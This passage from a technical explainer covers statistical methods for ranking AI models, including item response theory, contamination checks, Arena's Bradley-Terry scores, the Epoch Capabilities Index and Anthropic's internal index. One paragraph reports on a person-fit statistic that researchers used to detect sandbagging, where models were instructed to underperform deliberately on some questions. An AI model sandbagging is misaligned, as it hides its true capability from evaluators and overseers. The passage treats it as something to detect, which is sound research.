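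Systems can also be near-copies of each other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to study MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Only 869 of the models were distinct, and they covered just 50 combinations of model family and size. The paper treats this redundancy as harmless for estimating task parameters, which seems too optimistic if the copies share quirks. If a hundred variants of one model all fail a question for the same reason, their failures are not independent evidence that the question is hard. Refitting with one model per family and size would show whether the estimated difficulties depend on the copies. For confidence intervals, the analyst should resample whole families instead of single models.

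### Several kinds of ability

A single ability cannot describe systems that are good at different things. If one system has results mostly on coding and another mostly on law, a one-ability fit treats the difference between coding and law as a difference in difficulty. A several-dimensional model gives each system several abilities and each task a separate discrimination for each:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_{j1}\theta_{i1} + a_{j2}\theta_{i2} + \dots - d_j$$

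The last term, *d*, sets how hard the task is overall.

To check whether one ability is enough, the analyst compares how well models with one, two and more abilities fit the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each of the eight safety benchmarks, then tested how many underlying factors could explain the correlations between them. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an error measure (RMSEA) of 0.32, where values above 0.10 conventionally count as poor. Three factors explained 77% and passed another standard test of fit that two factors had failed. The team interpreted the three factors as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. One version of a further test favoured two factors, so the exact number is less certain than the finding that one is not enough.

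Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. An estimate of a single "safety" ability would therefore depend heavily on which of these two kinds of test a system had results for.

Estimating more abilities also takes more data. TinyBenchmarks, a method for shortening benchmarks, estimates up to 15 abilities from 395 models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested its fit in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* and found severe misfit on all five benchmarks they tried. Even when an item response model with several abilities fits well, it does not give one overall ranking until someone chooses how to weight the abilities.

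### Tasks that are easier for one family of models

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two systems with the same ability have different chances of solving it because they belong to different groups. For AI, the groups could be model families. One family might be used to a certain answer format, for example, or have had extra training on a particular programming library. The basic test adds a term to the formula:

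$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i-b_j) + \delta_j\,g_i$$

Here *g* is 1 for systems in the family and 0 for the others, so δ is the family's extra advantage on that task. The analyst first needs anchor tasks believed to be fair to both groups, because otherwise an advantage on every task would look the same as higher ability. The analyst then tests the remaining tasks. If δ is clearly nonzero for a task, the analyst either drops the task or gives it a separate difficulty for each group, then checks whether the ranking changes. A family with only two or three members provides little power to detect DIF.

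The effects can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for DIF between languages rather than model families, by comparing translated questions with the English versions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48.3% of the questions showed significant DIF on average, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 log-odds units, which is larger than Q's whole lead over P. Shifts in opposite directions partly cancel, but an analyst who links two systems by treating a translated question as the same task may still get the link wrong.

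Answer format can have a similar effect. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) looked for patterns in the models' right and wrong answers that overall ability and question difficulty did not explain. In several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, these patterns corresponded to which answer option was correct. Removing them from the scores changed the ranking, but the new ranking did not match the one produced by scoring the text of the options. So a statistical correction may not replace retesting the models with a better format.

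A broader check is to estimate the task parameters without one model family, then test how well those parameters work for that family. Li and colleagues did this for 321 models in the Mixtral family on ARC, a set of science questions. They built a short adaptive test from the results of 3,296 other models and used it to predict the Mixtral models' scores on the full benchmark. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 when they left out models at random. The parameters carried over reasonably well, though an average can hide large shifts in individual tasks.

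### Contaminated tasks

Contamination is a kind of differential item functioning (DIF) in which the group is the systems that saw the test questions during training. Zhou and colleagues found signs of contamination in many questions across their 11 benchmarks. The fit does not separate memory from skill, so it overestimates the contaminated system's ability. If most systems have seen a question, the question just appears easy in the fit.

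One check looks for odd patterns of answers. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the log-likelihood of system *i*'s answers, the person-fit statistic compares it with the value expected for a system of that ability:

$$l_z = \frac{\ell_i - E[\ell_i]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell_i)}}$$

A strongly negative value means that the system failed easy tasks while solving hard ones, as it might if some of the hard ones had leaked. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this statistic to find sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It detected at least 80% of cases where they had instructed a model to behave differently on only some questions, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It is less suited to finding changes that affect every answer. For example, a system that had memorised an entire benchmark would show no unusual pattern.

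The more direct check is to split tasks by date. Contamination is a likely cause if a system does much better on tasks published before its training cutoff than on later ones, and older systems that could not have seen either set show no such gap. The analyst can then rank the systems on the later tasks alone. If every system has seen the whole benchmark, the analyst needs new tasks.

### A leaderboard that changed order

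Li and colleagues re-ranked more than 3,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard using a three-parameter model. It adds a guessing rate, *c*, the chance that even a very weak model gets the answer right:

$$p_{ij} = c_j + \frac{1-c_j}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of the models by more than ten places on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But ten places is only about a third of one percent of the list, and accuracy and ability correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Many of the moves were probably between nearly tied models.

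Some differences were larger. On WinoGrande, another test of common sense, two models both answered 83.3% of the questions correctly but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which Li and colleagues say is stronger evidence of ability than success on easy ones. But difficulty alone does not justify the higher estimate, since every model had answered every question. The harder questions counted for more here mainly because they also discriminated better.

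Whether to rank models by accuracy or by estimated ability depends on the claim. Accuracy is by definition the right ranking for a claim about what share of these particular questions each model answers correctly. Ability can be the better ranking only if it better predicts how the models would do on other tasks.

Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they split each benchmark's questions into random halves and compared the rankings from each half. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for accuracy. The correlation was also higher for ability on the other four benchmarks, by smaller margins. Second, they compared the rankings from related benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, the correlation was 0.738 for ability and 0.504 for accuracy. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions,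 it was 0.904 for ability and 0.439 for accuracy.

The split-half result is weak evidence, because a ranking can be stable and still wrong. Ranking the models alphabetically, for example, would give a perfect correlation between the halves. The comparison across benchmarks is better evidence because the questions differ, but both sets of ability estimates could share the same distortion.

A more decisive test would use only the pairs of models that the two rankings order differently. The tester would give both models in each pair new tasks from the target set that were not used in the fit, and count how often each ranking had placed the more successful model higher. If the ability ranking is right clearly more than half the time, it is the better one for predicting which model will solve more of the target tasks. If neither ranking is, the models are too close to separate with that many tasks,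 and the change in order is not worth reporting.

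## Rank systems from pairwise comparisons

Item response models need a score for every attempt, but many tasks have no answer key. Nobody can mark a wedding speech right or wrong, though most people can say which of two speeches they prefer. Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, ranks AI systems by such preferences. In each contest, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed systems, and votes for one or declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes on some 50 systems by January 2024.

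A system's win rate depends on its opponents, just as its average score depends on the tasks. The usual correction is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Each system gets one strength, β, and the chance that system *i* beats system *j* depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

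This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a task, so the opponent's strength replaces the task's difficulty. The prompt's difficulty cancels out because both systems answer the same prompt. The strengths are therefore purely relative. If every system improved by the same amount, the expected votes would stay the same, so a high rating doesn't show that a system's answers are good.

An analyst can fit the model with ordinary logistic regression. Each battle is one row of data, with 1 in the first system's column, −1 in the second system's column and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the first system won and 0 if it lost. The regression estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, with one system's strength fixed at zero.

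Arena converts the result to a scale like the one used in chess:

$$\text{Arena score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta$$

A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a battle, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%. Small gaps near the top of the leaderboard therefore make very little practical difference, and they can also be noise. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a score based on *n* votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√*n*, or 6 points for 3,000 votes.

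Arena originally used Elo ratings, which chess federations update after each game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K\,(\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. The order of games matters. If two players start level, *K* is 32 and each wins one game against the other, the player who won first finishes about 3 points lower. That makes sense for people, whose form changes, but not for a fixed AI model. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that such running scores adapt to new conditions but never settle, while scores fitted to all the data at once settle but do not adapt. Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the group that then ran the site, reports much more stable ratings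 as a result.

### Ties

The basic formula does not account for ties. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Another option is to drop ties, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose A and C each have 100 battles against B. A wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50, while C wins 56 and loses 44. Without the ties, A leads with a win rate of 60% to C's 56%. With ties as half wins, C leads with 56% to A's 55%.

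Davidson's model (1970) treats a tie as a third outcome. If *d* is the difference in strength, the chances of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions

$$e^{d/2} \;:\; e^{-d/2} \;:\; \nu$$

where ν measures how readily voters call a tie. An analyst can let ν differ between pairs, which separates how often two systems tie from which one people prefer when they do choose.

### A chain across different prompts

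Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles and B beats C in 60%. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. Log-odds add along a chain, so odds multiply:

$$1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25 \qquad\qquad \frac{2.25}{1+2.25} \approx 69\%$$

The model therefore predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is the same inference used earlier to link systems through shared tasks, and it works only if each system's strength stays the same from one comparison to the next.

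Now suppose all the A–B votes came from coding prompts and all the B–C votes from chat prompts. The true win rates could be these.

| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% (observed) | 20% | 27% |
| Chat | 20% | 60% (observed) | 27% |

C beats A 73% of the time on both kinds of prompt, but the chain ranks A above C, even though the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each row. This happens because B is strong at chat and weak at coding, so beating B at coding is little evidence of how A would do at chat. More votes of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. Comparing A and C on chat requires A's chat results against B, C or another linked system.

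Differences between voters can also make the chain rule fail. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 60% of users rank six systems in one order and 40% rank them in reverse. Each system then wins 60% of votes against any system below it in the majority's order, even when the two are far apart and the chain rule would predict a higher share. A single ranking also serves the 40% badly because it puts their favourite last.

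### When the scores have no unique, finite answer

Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model has a single finite best fit if and only if, for every way of dividing the systems into two groups, some system in each group has beaten a system in the other.

If no system in one group has been compared with any system in another, we can rank systems within each group but not across them, as in a disconnected score table. If the groups have been compared but one won every time, the fit keeps improving as the estimated gap between them grows, so the best estimate is infinite. This happens easily with a new system, such as one that has won all of its first 20 battles.

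One can check the condition by drawing an arrow from the loser of each battle to the winner. The condition holds if every system can be reached from every other by following the arrows. This is stricter than the test for a connected score table, which ignores direction. If ties count as half wins, a single tie adds an arrow in each direction. Software that pulls extreme estimates towards the average will print finite scores even when the condition fails, but the gap between groups that the arrows don't connect in both directions then comes from the software's settings.

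The condition is only a minimum, because one win in each direction between two groups is very little evidence of the size of the gap. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven systems of known strength. The fit recovered the true order when every pair could meet, but put the four weakest systems in the wrong order when only some pairs could.

### A system leaves halfway

Arena retires systems by no longer showing them to voters, and the prompts change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated both changes together. Four systems were compared in 1,000 battles mostly on Task 1, then in another 1,000 as the mix shifted towards Task 2. In one scenario all four stayed to the end, and in the other one system, D, was retired after the first phase. The simulation used these win rates for the first-named system in each pair.

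| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% (10% ties) | 50% (20% ties) |
| A against C | 40% | 50% (20% ties) |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

When D left, A and D ended up too low and B and C too high, compared with when all four stayed.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the first phase uses only Task 1 and the second uses only Task 2, all available pairs meet equally often, and the results match the win rates exactly. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives these orders.

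| Battles counted | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Task 1 only | B, C, A, D |
| Task 2 only | A, D, B, C |
| Both phases, all four stay | A, B, D, C |
| Both phases, D leaves halfway | B, A, C, D |

D would usually have beaten B and C on Task 2 and lost to A, so its departure removes likely losses for B and C and likely wins for A. D's own score comes only from the task it does badly. The fitted model gives C a 69% chance of beating D, although D would have won 60% of their battles if it had stayed.

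In the third row, A and B are close, as are D and C, so luck alone could swap either pair in a run of 2,000 battles. Luck could hardly explain how far D fell. The order with all four present is correct only for that mix of tasks, though Singh and colleagues treat it as the true order. For someone who cares about current prompts, which are mostly Task 2, the relevant order is A, D, B, C.

### Retirements and changing prompts on Arena

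On the real site, both the mix of prompts and the set of systems in battles have changed. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024, while Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024 and then fell to 6.2%. Of 243 public systems, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Officially or not, 80% of proprietary systems and 88% to 89% of those with downloadable weights were retired.

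These figures make a distorted ranking plausible, but they don't show how large the distortion was. Measuring it would take new votes on the retired systems. Singh and colleagues also warn that Arena's network of battles could split into separate groups, but they don't show that this happened. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own systems on the leaderboard.

In its reply, Arena disputed other parts of the paper, mainly those about private testing, but not the retirement simulation. It promised to mark retired systems clearly. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that a public list records every retirement and that public systems typically have an equal chance of selection, though new and leading ones get extra battles. Old votes from battles against retired systems still count because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*,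 those votes carry information about the remaining systems. This is true as long as the prompts are comparable.

Arena also improved its reweighting of battles in July 2025. A method of this kind appears in Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper, which divides each battle's contribution to the fit by the probability of selecting that pair:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(\text{pair}_t)} \times \text{loss}_t$$

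The loss measures how badly the model predicted the vote. When one strength per system cannot describe all the results, the fitted scores depend on which pairs meet most often. The weights remove that dependence by making frequent pairs count no more in total than rare ones.

According to Arena's policy, scores therefore "remain unbiased" however Arena sets the selection probabilities. This is true when only the choice of opponents changes, but not when the prompts change. In the simplified retirement example, giving all six pairs equal weight leaves the order at B, A, C, D, because D still has no votes on Task 2. The weights can even increase the bias by counting a retired system's few old battles more heavily.

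The reweighting widened the confidence intervals, so more systems are now effectively tied. Arena shows this by giving each system a range of possible ranks beside its raw rank. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose whole interval lies above its own.

Like the prompts, a system can change. In July 2026, after Claude Fable 5 had returned with stricter safeguards, Arena recalculated its scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1.

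### Battles between closely related systems

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the chain rule on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. The rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. Theorists have long expected the rule to fail for near-copies. Two versions of the same model give similar answers, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better one should win more often than its general popularity suggests.

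To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier *k* for each kind of relationship:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = k\,(\beta_i-\beta_j)$$

Unrelated models have a *k* of 1. A larger *k* means that votes are more one-sided than the scores predict.

| Relationship | Pairs | *k*, ties dropped | 95% interval | *k*, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
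| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Same developer, other generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

A *k* of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 non-tied votes, while their results against other models predicted 60.3%. The effect shrinks when ties count as half wins, because each tie moves the win rate towards 50% and related models tie more often (43% to 44% of votes, against 35% for unrelated models).

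The multipliers stayed above 1 when Bakshi and colleagues used only coding prompts, only non-coding prompts, or only English, and when they used separate scores for 20 topics. They checked these cases because different prompts for different pairs could produce a similar pattern. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1 (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17). The cause is less certain than the effect, because voters with different tastes could also produce the effect.

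Correcting for the relationships between models barely changed the leaderboard. Scores shifted by 2.2 points on average and by no more than 8, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the scores. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because the leaderboard makes the two versions look too evenly matched. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this problem. In simulations, about 260 direct votes typically gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, however many votes there were.

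### Adjusting for the prompts

One remedy is to add a covariate, a recorded feature of the battle, to the formula:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_i-\beta_j+\gamma x$$

Here *x* could be the difference in length between the two answers, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. Arena's style control works this way for length and formatting, and LMArena has published the code. The adjusted ranking estimates which system people would prefer if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted. Someone choosing a product may care more about the unadjusted ranking, since the product's users will see the answers with their original length and formatting.

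In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles, and it needed two more covariates as a result. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and systems from the same organisation as the earlier answers in the conversation had an advantage. The new votes also shifted the mix of prompts again, towards longer and harder prompts and more coding.

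Prompt type needs a different kind of term. Both systems in a battle face the same coding prompt, so labelling it "coding" favours neither. The analyst has to let each system's strength vary with the type:

$$\beta_{i,t} = \beta_i + u_{i,t}$$

The term *u* is system *i*'s extra strength on prompts of type *t*. In the coding and chat example, including this term would show that B's strength changes with prompt type, provided that B had also been compared with A or C on the other type of prompt. For an overall score, the analyst averages each system's strengths over the target mix of prompt types, as in stratification.

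The simplest version is to fit a separate leaderboard independently for each type. In November 2025, Arena introduced eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including law, medicine and software, and one for expert-level prompts. Only 5.5% of prompts count as expert-level, so if votes are spread in the same way, the standard errors on that leaderboard are about four times those of the full leaderboard. Each leaderboard also has to meet Ford's condition with its own votes. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a more flexible method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which estimates the scores as a function of the prompt.

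An analyst who wants a single ranking can instead reweight the prompts. Within each pair of systems, every vote gets a weight equal to its prompt type's target share divided by that type's actual share. Suppose 80% of a pair's 1,000 votes come from chat and 20% from coding, and the target is an even split. Each chat vote then gets a weight of 0.625 and each coding vote a weight of 2.5. The weighted votes carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones, because the 200 coding votes now make up half the total weight.

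Weighting cannot correct for a task type on which a system has no votes. If D is retired before Task 2 becomes common, the analyst can rank D on Task 1 alone or bring it back for new battles. Keeping a few older systems in a small share of battles would supply votes on tasks that become common later, as long as the developers still make those systems available.

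## Put different benchmarks on one scale

Item response models require data on which tasks each system solved, but many published results give only a percentage for a whole benchmark. Two systems released a couple of years apart may also have no benchmark in common. An analyst can still link such systems by treating each benchmark as one large task with its own difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

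Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response formula with a benchmark in place of a task, so the slope corresponds to discrimination.

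Equally difficult benchmarks can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points between scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

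Suppose we know only that one model scored 59% on WeirdML and another scored 65% on ARC-AGI. The formula puts the first model at an ECI of 150 and the second at about 148, even though the second has the higher percentage. The slope also determines how much an error in the score matters. In the middle of the range, a score five percentage points too high raises the implied ECI by about 2.5 points on WeirdML and about 1 point on ARC-AGI.

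### From published scores to an index

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took results for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relied on developers' own reports for 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, so self-reported scores probably affect comparisons with older models the most.

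Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for faulty questions. On four-option questions, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors, so the highest possible score was 57% and a score of 40% becomes about 70%.

If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This suits a claim about what a model can do at its best, but it favours models tested at more settings. If four settings were equally good and each score had a random error of about 2 points, the highest would be about 2 points too high on average. A model's ECI can also combine results from different settings, so it may not describe any single system that someone could use.

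The fit is Bayesian, which means that it produces many plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best set. Each observed score scatters around its expected value μ with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The noise level σ differs between benchmarks, and the scatter shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Besides luck, the noise includes any unusual strength a model has at the kind of work in one benchmark.

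As with any item response model, the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every plausible set of values. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's 90% interval describes its position relative to them. New evidence about an anchor model changes the other models' scores. For example, if new results showed GPT-5 to be weaker than it had seemed, its score would stay at 150 and the scores of the models above it would rise.

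Overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are tied, because some of the uncertainty is common to both. It is better to calculate the difference between the two models in each plausible set of scores and count how often each model leads.

A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how strong a model is. On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 170 should score 99.4% and one with an ECI of 180 should score 99.9%, so a single faulty question could hide a ten-point difference in ECI. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

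### How well one number fits

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one-fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used the same formula but fitted it by least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

To check the fit, Ho and colleagues compared each actual score with the one the formula gives. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Because the formula had already been fitted to these scores, the percentages measure how well one number per model summarises known results, not how well it would predict new ones. They also note that the ranking agrees with users' impressions, for example by placing GPT-5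 above o3, but this is a weak test because almost any reasonable average would put those two in the same order.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it, because few models have scored well on these benchmarks yet. If models with an ECI of 150 score 2% on a new benchmark, its difficulty is about 169 if its slope is like ARC-AGI's, but about 199 if its slope is like WeirdML's. Weaker models' scores barely help to distinguish these cases, because a model at 140 would score 0.3% in the first and 0.9% in the second. When a stronger model then scores 30%, that result alone implies a capability of about 165 in the first case or 188 in the second, and only the model's scores on other benchmarks can show which is closer.

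The choice of benchmarks also implicitly weights what is measured. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any new test data. The current list has several related pairs, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Fitting results on individual questions, where they are available, would avoid this problem.

### Models that are stronger in some fields

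A single score cannot show that a model is better at programming than at mathematics. In the 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

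The pattern has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

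Suppose two models are identical, each with a capability of 155 in software and 145 in mathematics. If one has only software scores and the other only mathematics scores, the index will put them about ten points apart, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A reader comparing two models should therefore check which benchmarks each model's score comes from, and use a field-specific index for a claim about only one field.

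### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, mainly from internal benchmark results. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic warns that these scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 on both scales, but one shared point does not ensure that a ten-point difference means the same on both. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without Anthropic's internal results.

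The September card gives these estimates. For two of the models, Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes earlier figures from July.

| | July estimate | September estimate | 95% interval in September | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (in July, as Fable 5) | 161 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

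The *n* is presumably the number of benchmark results behind each estimate. Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so old models' values change. Opus 5's value fell by 1.4 points between July and September, which is more than Mythos 5.1's lead over it. Comparing Opus 5's July value with Mythos 5.1's September value would therefore put Opus 5 ahead, although Anthropic's index ranks Mythos 5.1 higher. A ranking should never mix values from different versions of an index.

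The intervals are also narrower than they should be if readers take them to cover the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these refits have most of their benchmarks in common, so they agree more than independent tests would. If a model's estimate behaves roughly like an average over its benchmarks, the spread of the refits is only about half the true standard error:

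$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.8}{0.8}} = 0.5$$

The published intervals are about ten points wide, while neighbouring models in the table differ by about 1.3 points. Intervals about twice as wide would be more realistic.

### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic uses the AECI to help judge whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, which is a threshold in its safety policy. One sign it looks for is a bend in the index's trend over time. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a "slope ratio", which divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the data and method. Anthropic attributed the bend to particular advances by human researchers.

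By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump. Later models stayed above the old trend line by a similar margin, whereas a lasting increase in speed would have widened the gap. The estimates fit that conclusion, but there seem to be too few data to establish it. In the units of Ho and colleagues, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart. The same two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so the old rate was roughly 13 points a year. If Anthropic's points are about the same size, a doubling of speed would have added between 5 and 6 points from April to September, which is about half the width of the published interval for Mythos 5.1. Errors common to all the models partly cancel in a trend, but it is still hard to tell a jump from a change of speed over such a short period.

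It is also easy to detect a bend in a trend where there is none. Ho and colleagues simulated progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and under moderate noise their method detected the change within two to three months. But it also reported a change 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. On real data, it found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024, just under their threshold of two.

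An index also cannot show why progress has or hasn't sped up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports no sustained doubling attributable to AI, this time citing internal measures. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Mowshowitz cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is compatible with an index that keeps rising at the same rate. If improvements are getting harder to find, faster research may be needed just to maintain the old rate, and Anthropic says that AI use has been a key factor in maintaining it.

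### Fill in the missing scores

Matrix completion predicts the empty cells of the score table from the filled ones. Netflix-style recommendation systems similarly use other people's ratings to predict how a viewer would rate a film. BenchPress, the method of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, applies matrix completion to their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks.

BenchPress first converts percentages to log-odds and rescales each benchmark to the same average and spread. It then predicts each cell as

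$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + \text{model}_m + \text{benchmark}_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first three terms are the overall average, the model's usual distance from it, and the benchmark's usual distance from it, much as in the fixed-effects formula. The two products allow for models that suit some benchmarks better than others. Each product multiplies one of the model's two numbers, *u*, by the benchmark's matching number, *v*, which raises the predicted score if the two have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. BenchPress chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores, with a penalty on large values, and converts the results back to percentages.

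In the completed table, the first of the two main factors is general capability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second separates kinds of work, with long documents and coding towards one end and web search by agents and competition mathematics towards the other. The ECI has only a general capability factor, so it cannot represent this difference between kinds of work.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two and got worse with more. They also found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation in parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence, because those parts were small. The one with the most benchmarks had 13 but only six models, so five factors would have explained all of its variation whatever the scores were.

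To test the predictions, they hid a random half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. In a harder test, they predicted scores for 27 newly released models using only older data and five scores from each new model. The median error was 4.83 points.

BenchPress put 92.1% of model pairs in the right order on a given benchmark when the test allowed a five-point margin on the true scores. This makes it useful for estimating roughly where a model stands, but much less useful for choosing between the leading models, which are often less than five points apart. BenchPress also gives a 90% interval for each prediction, which is a better guide to that prediction's reliability than the median error because some scores are much harder to predict than others.

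### Hidden scores and scores that never existed

The tests above used cells with published scores. The cells an analyst wants to fill have no published score, and they may differ systematically from the ones tested.

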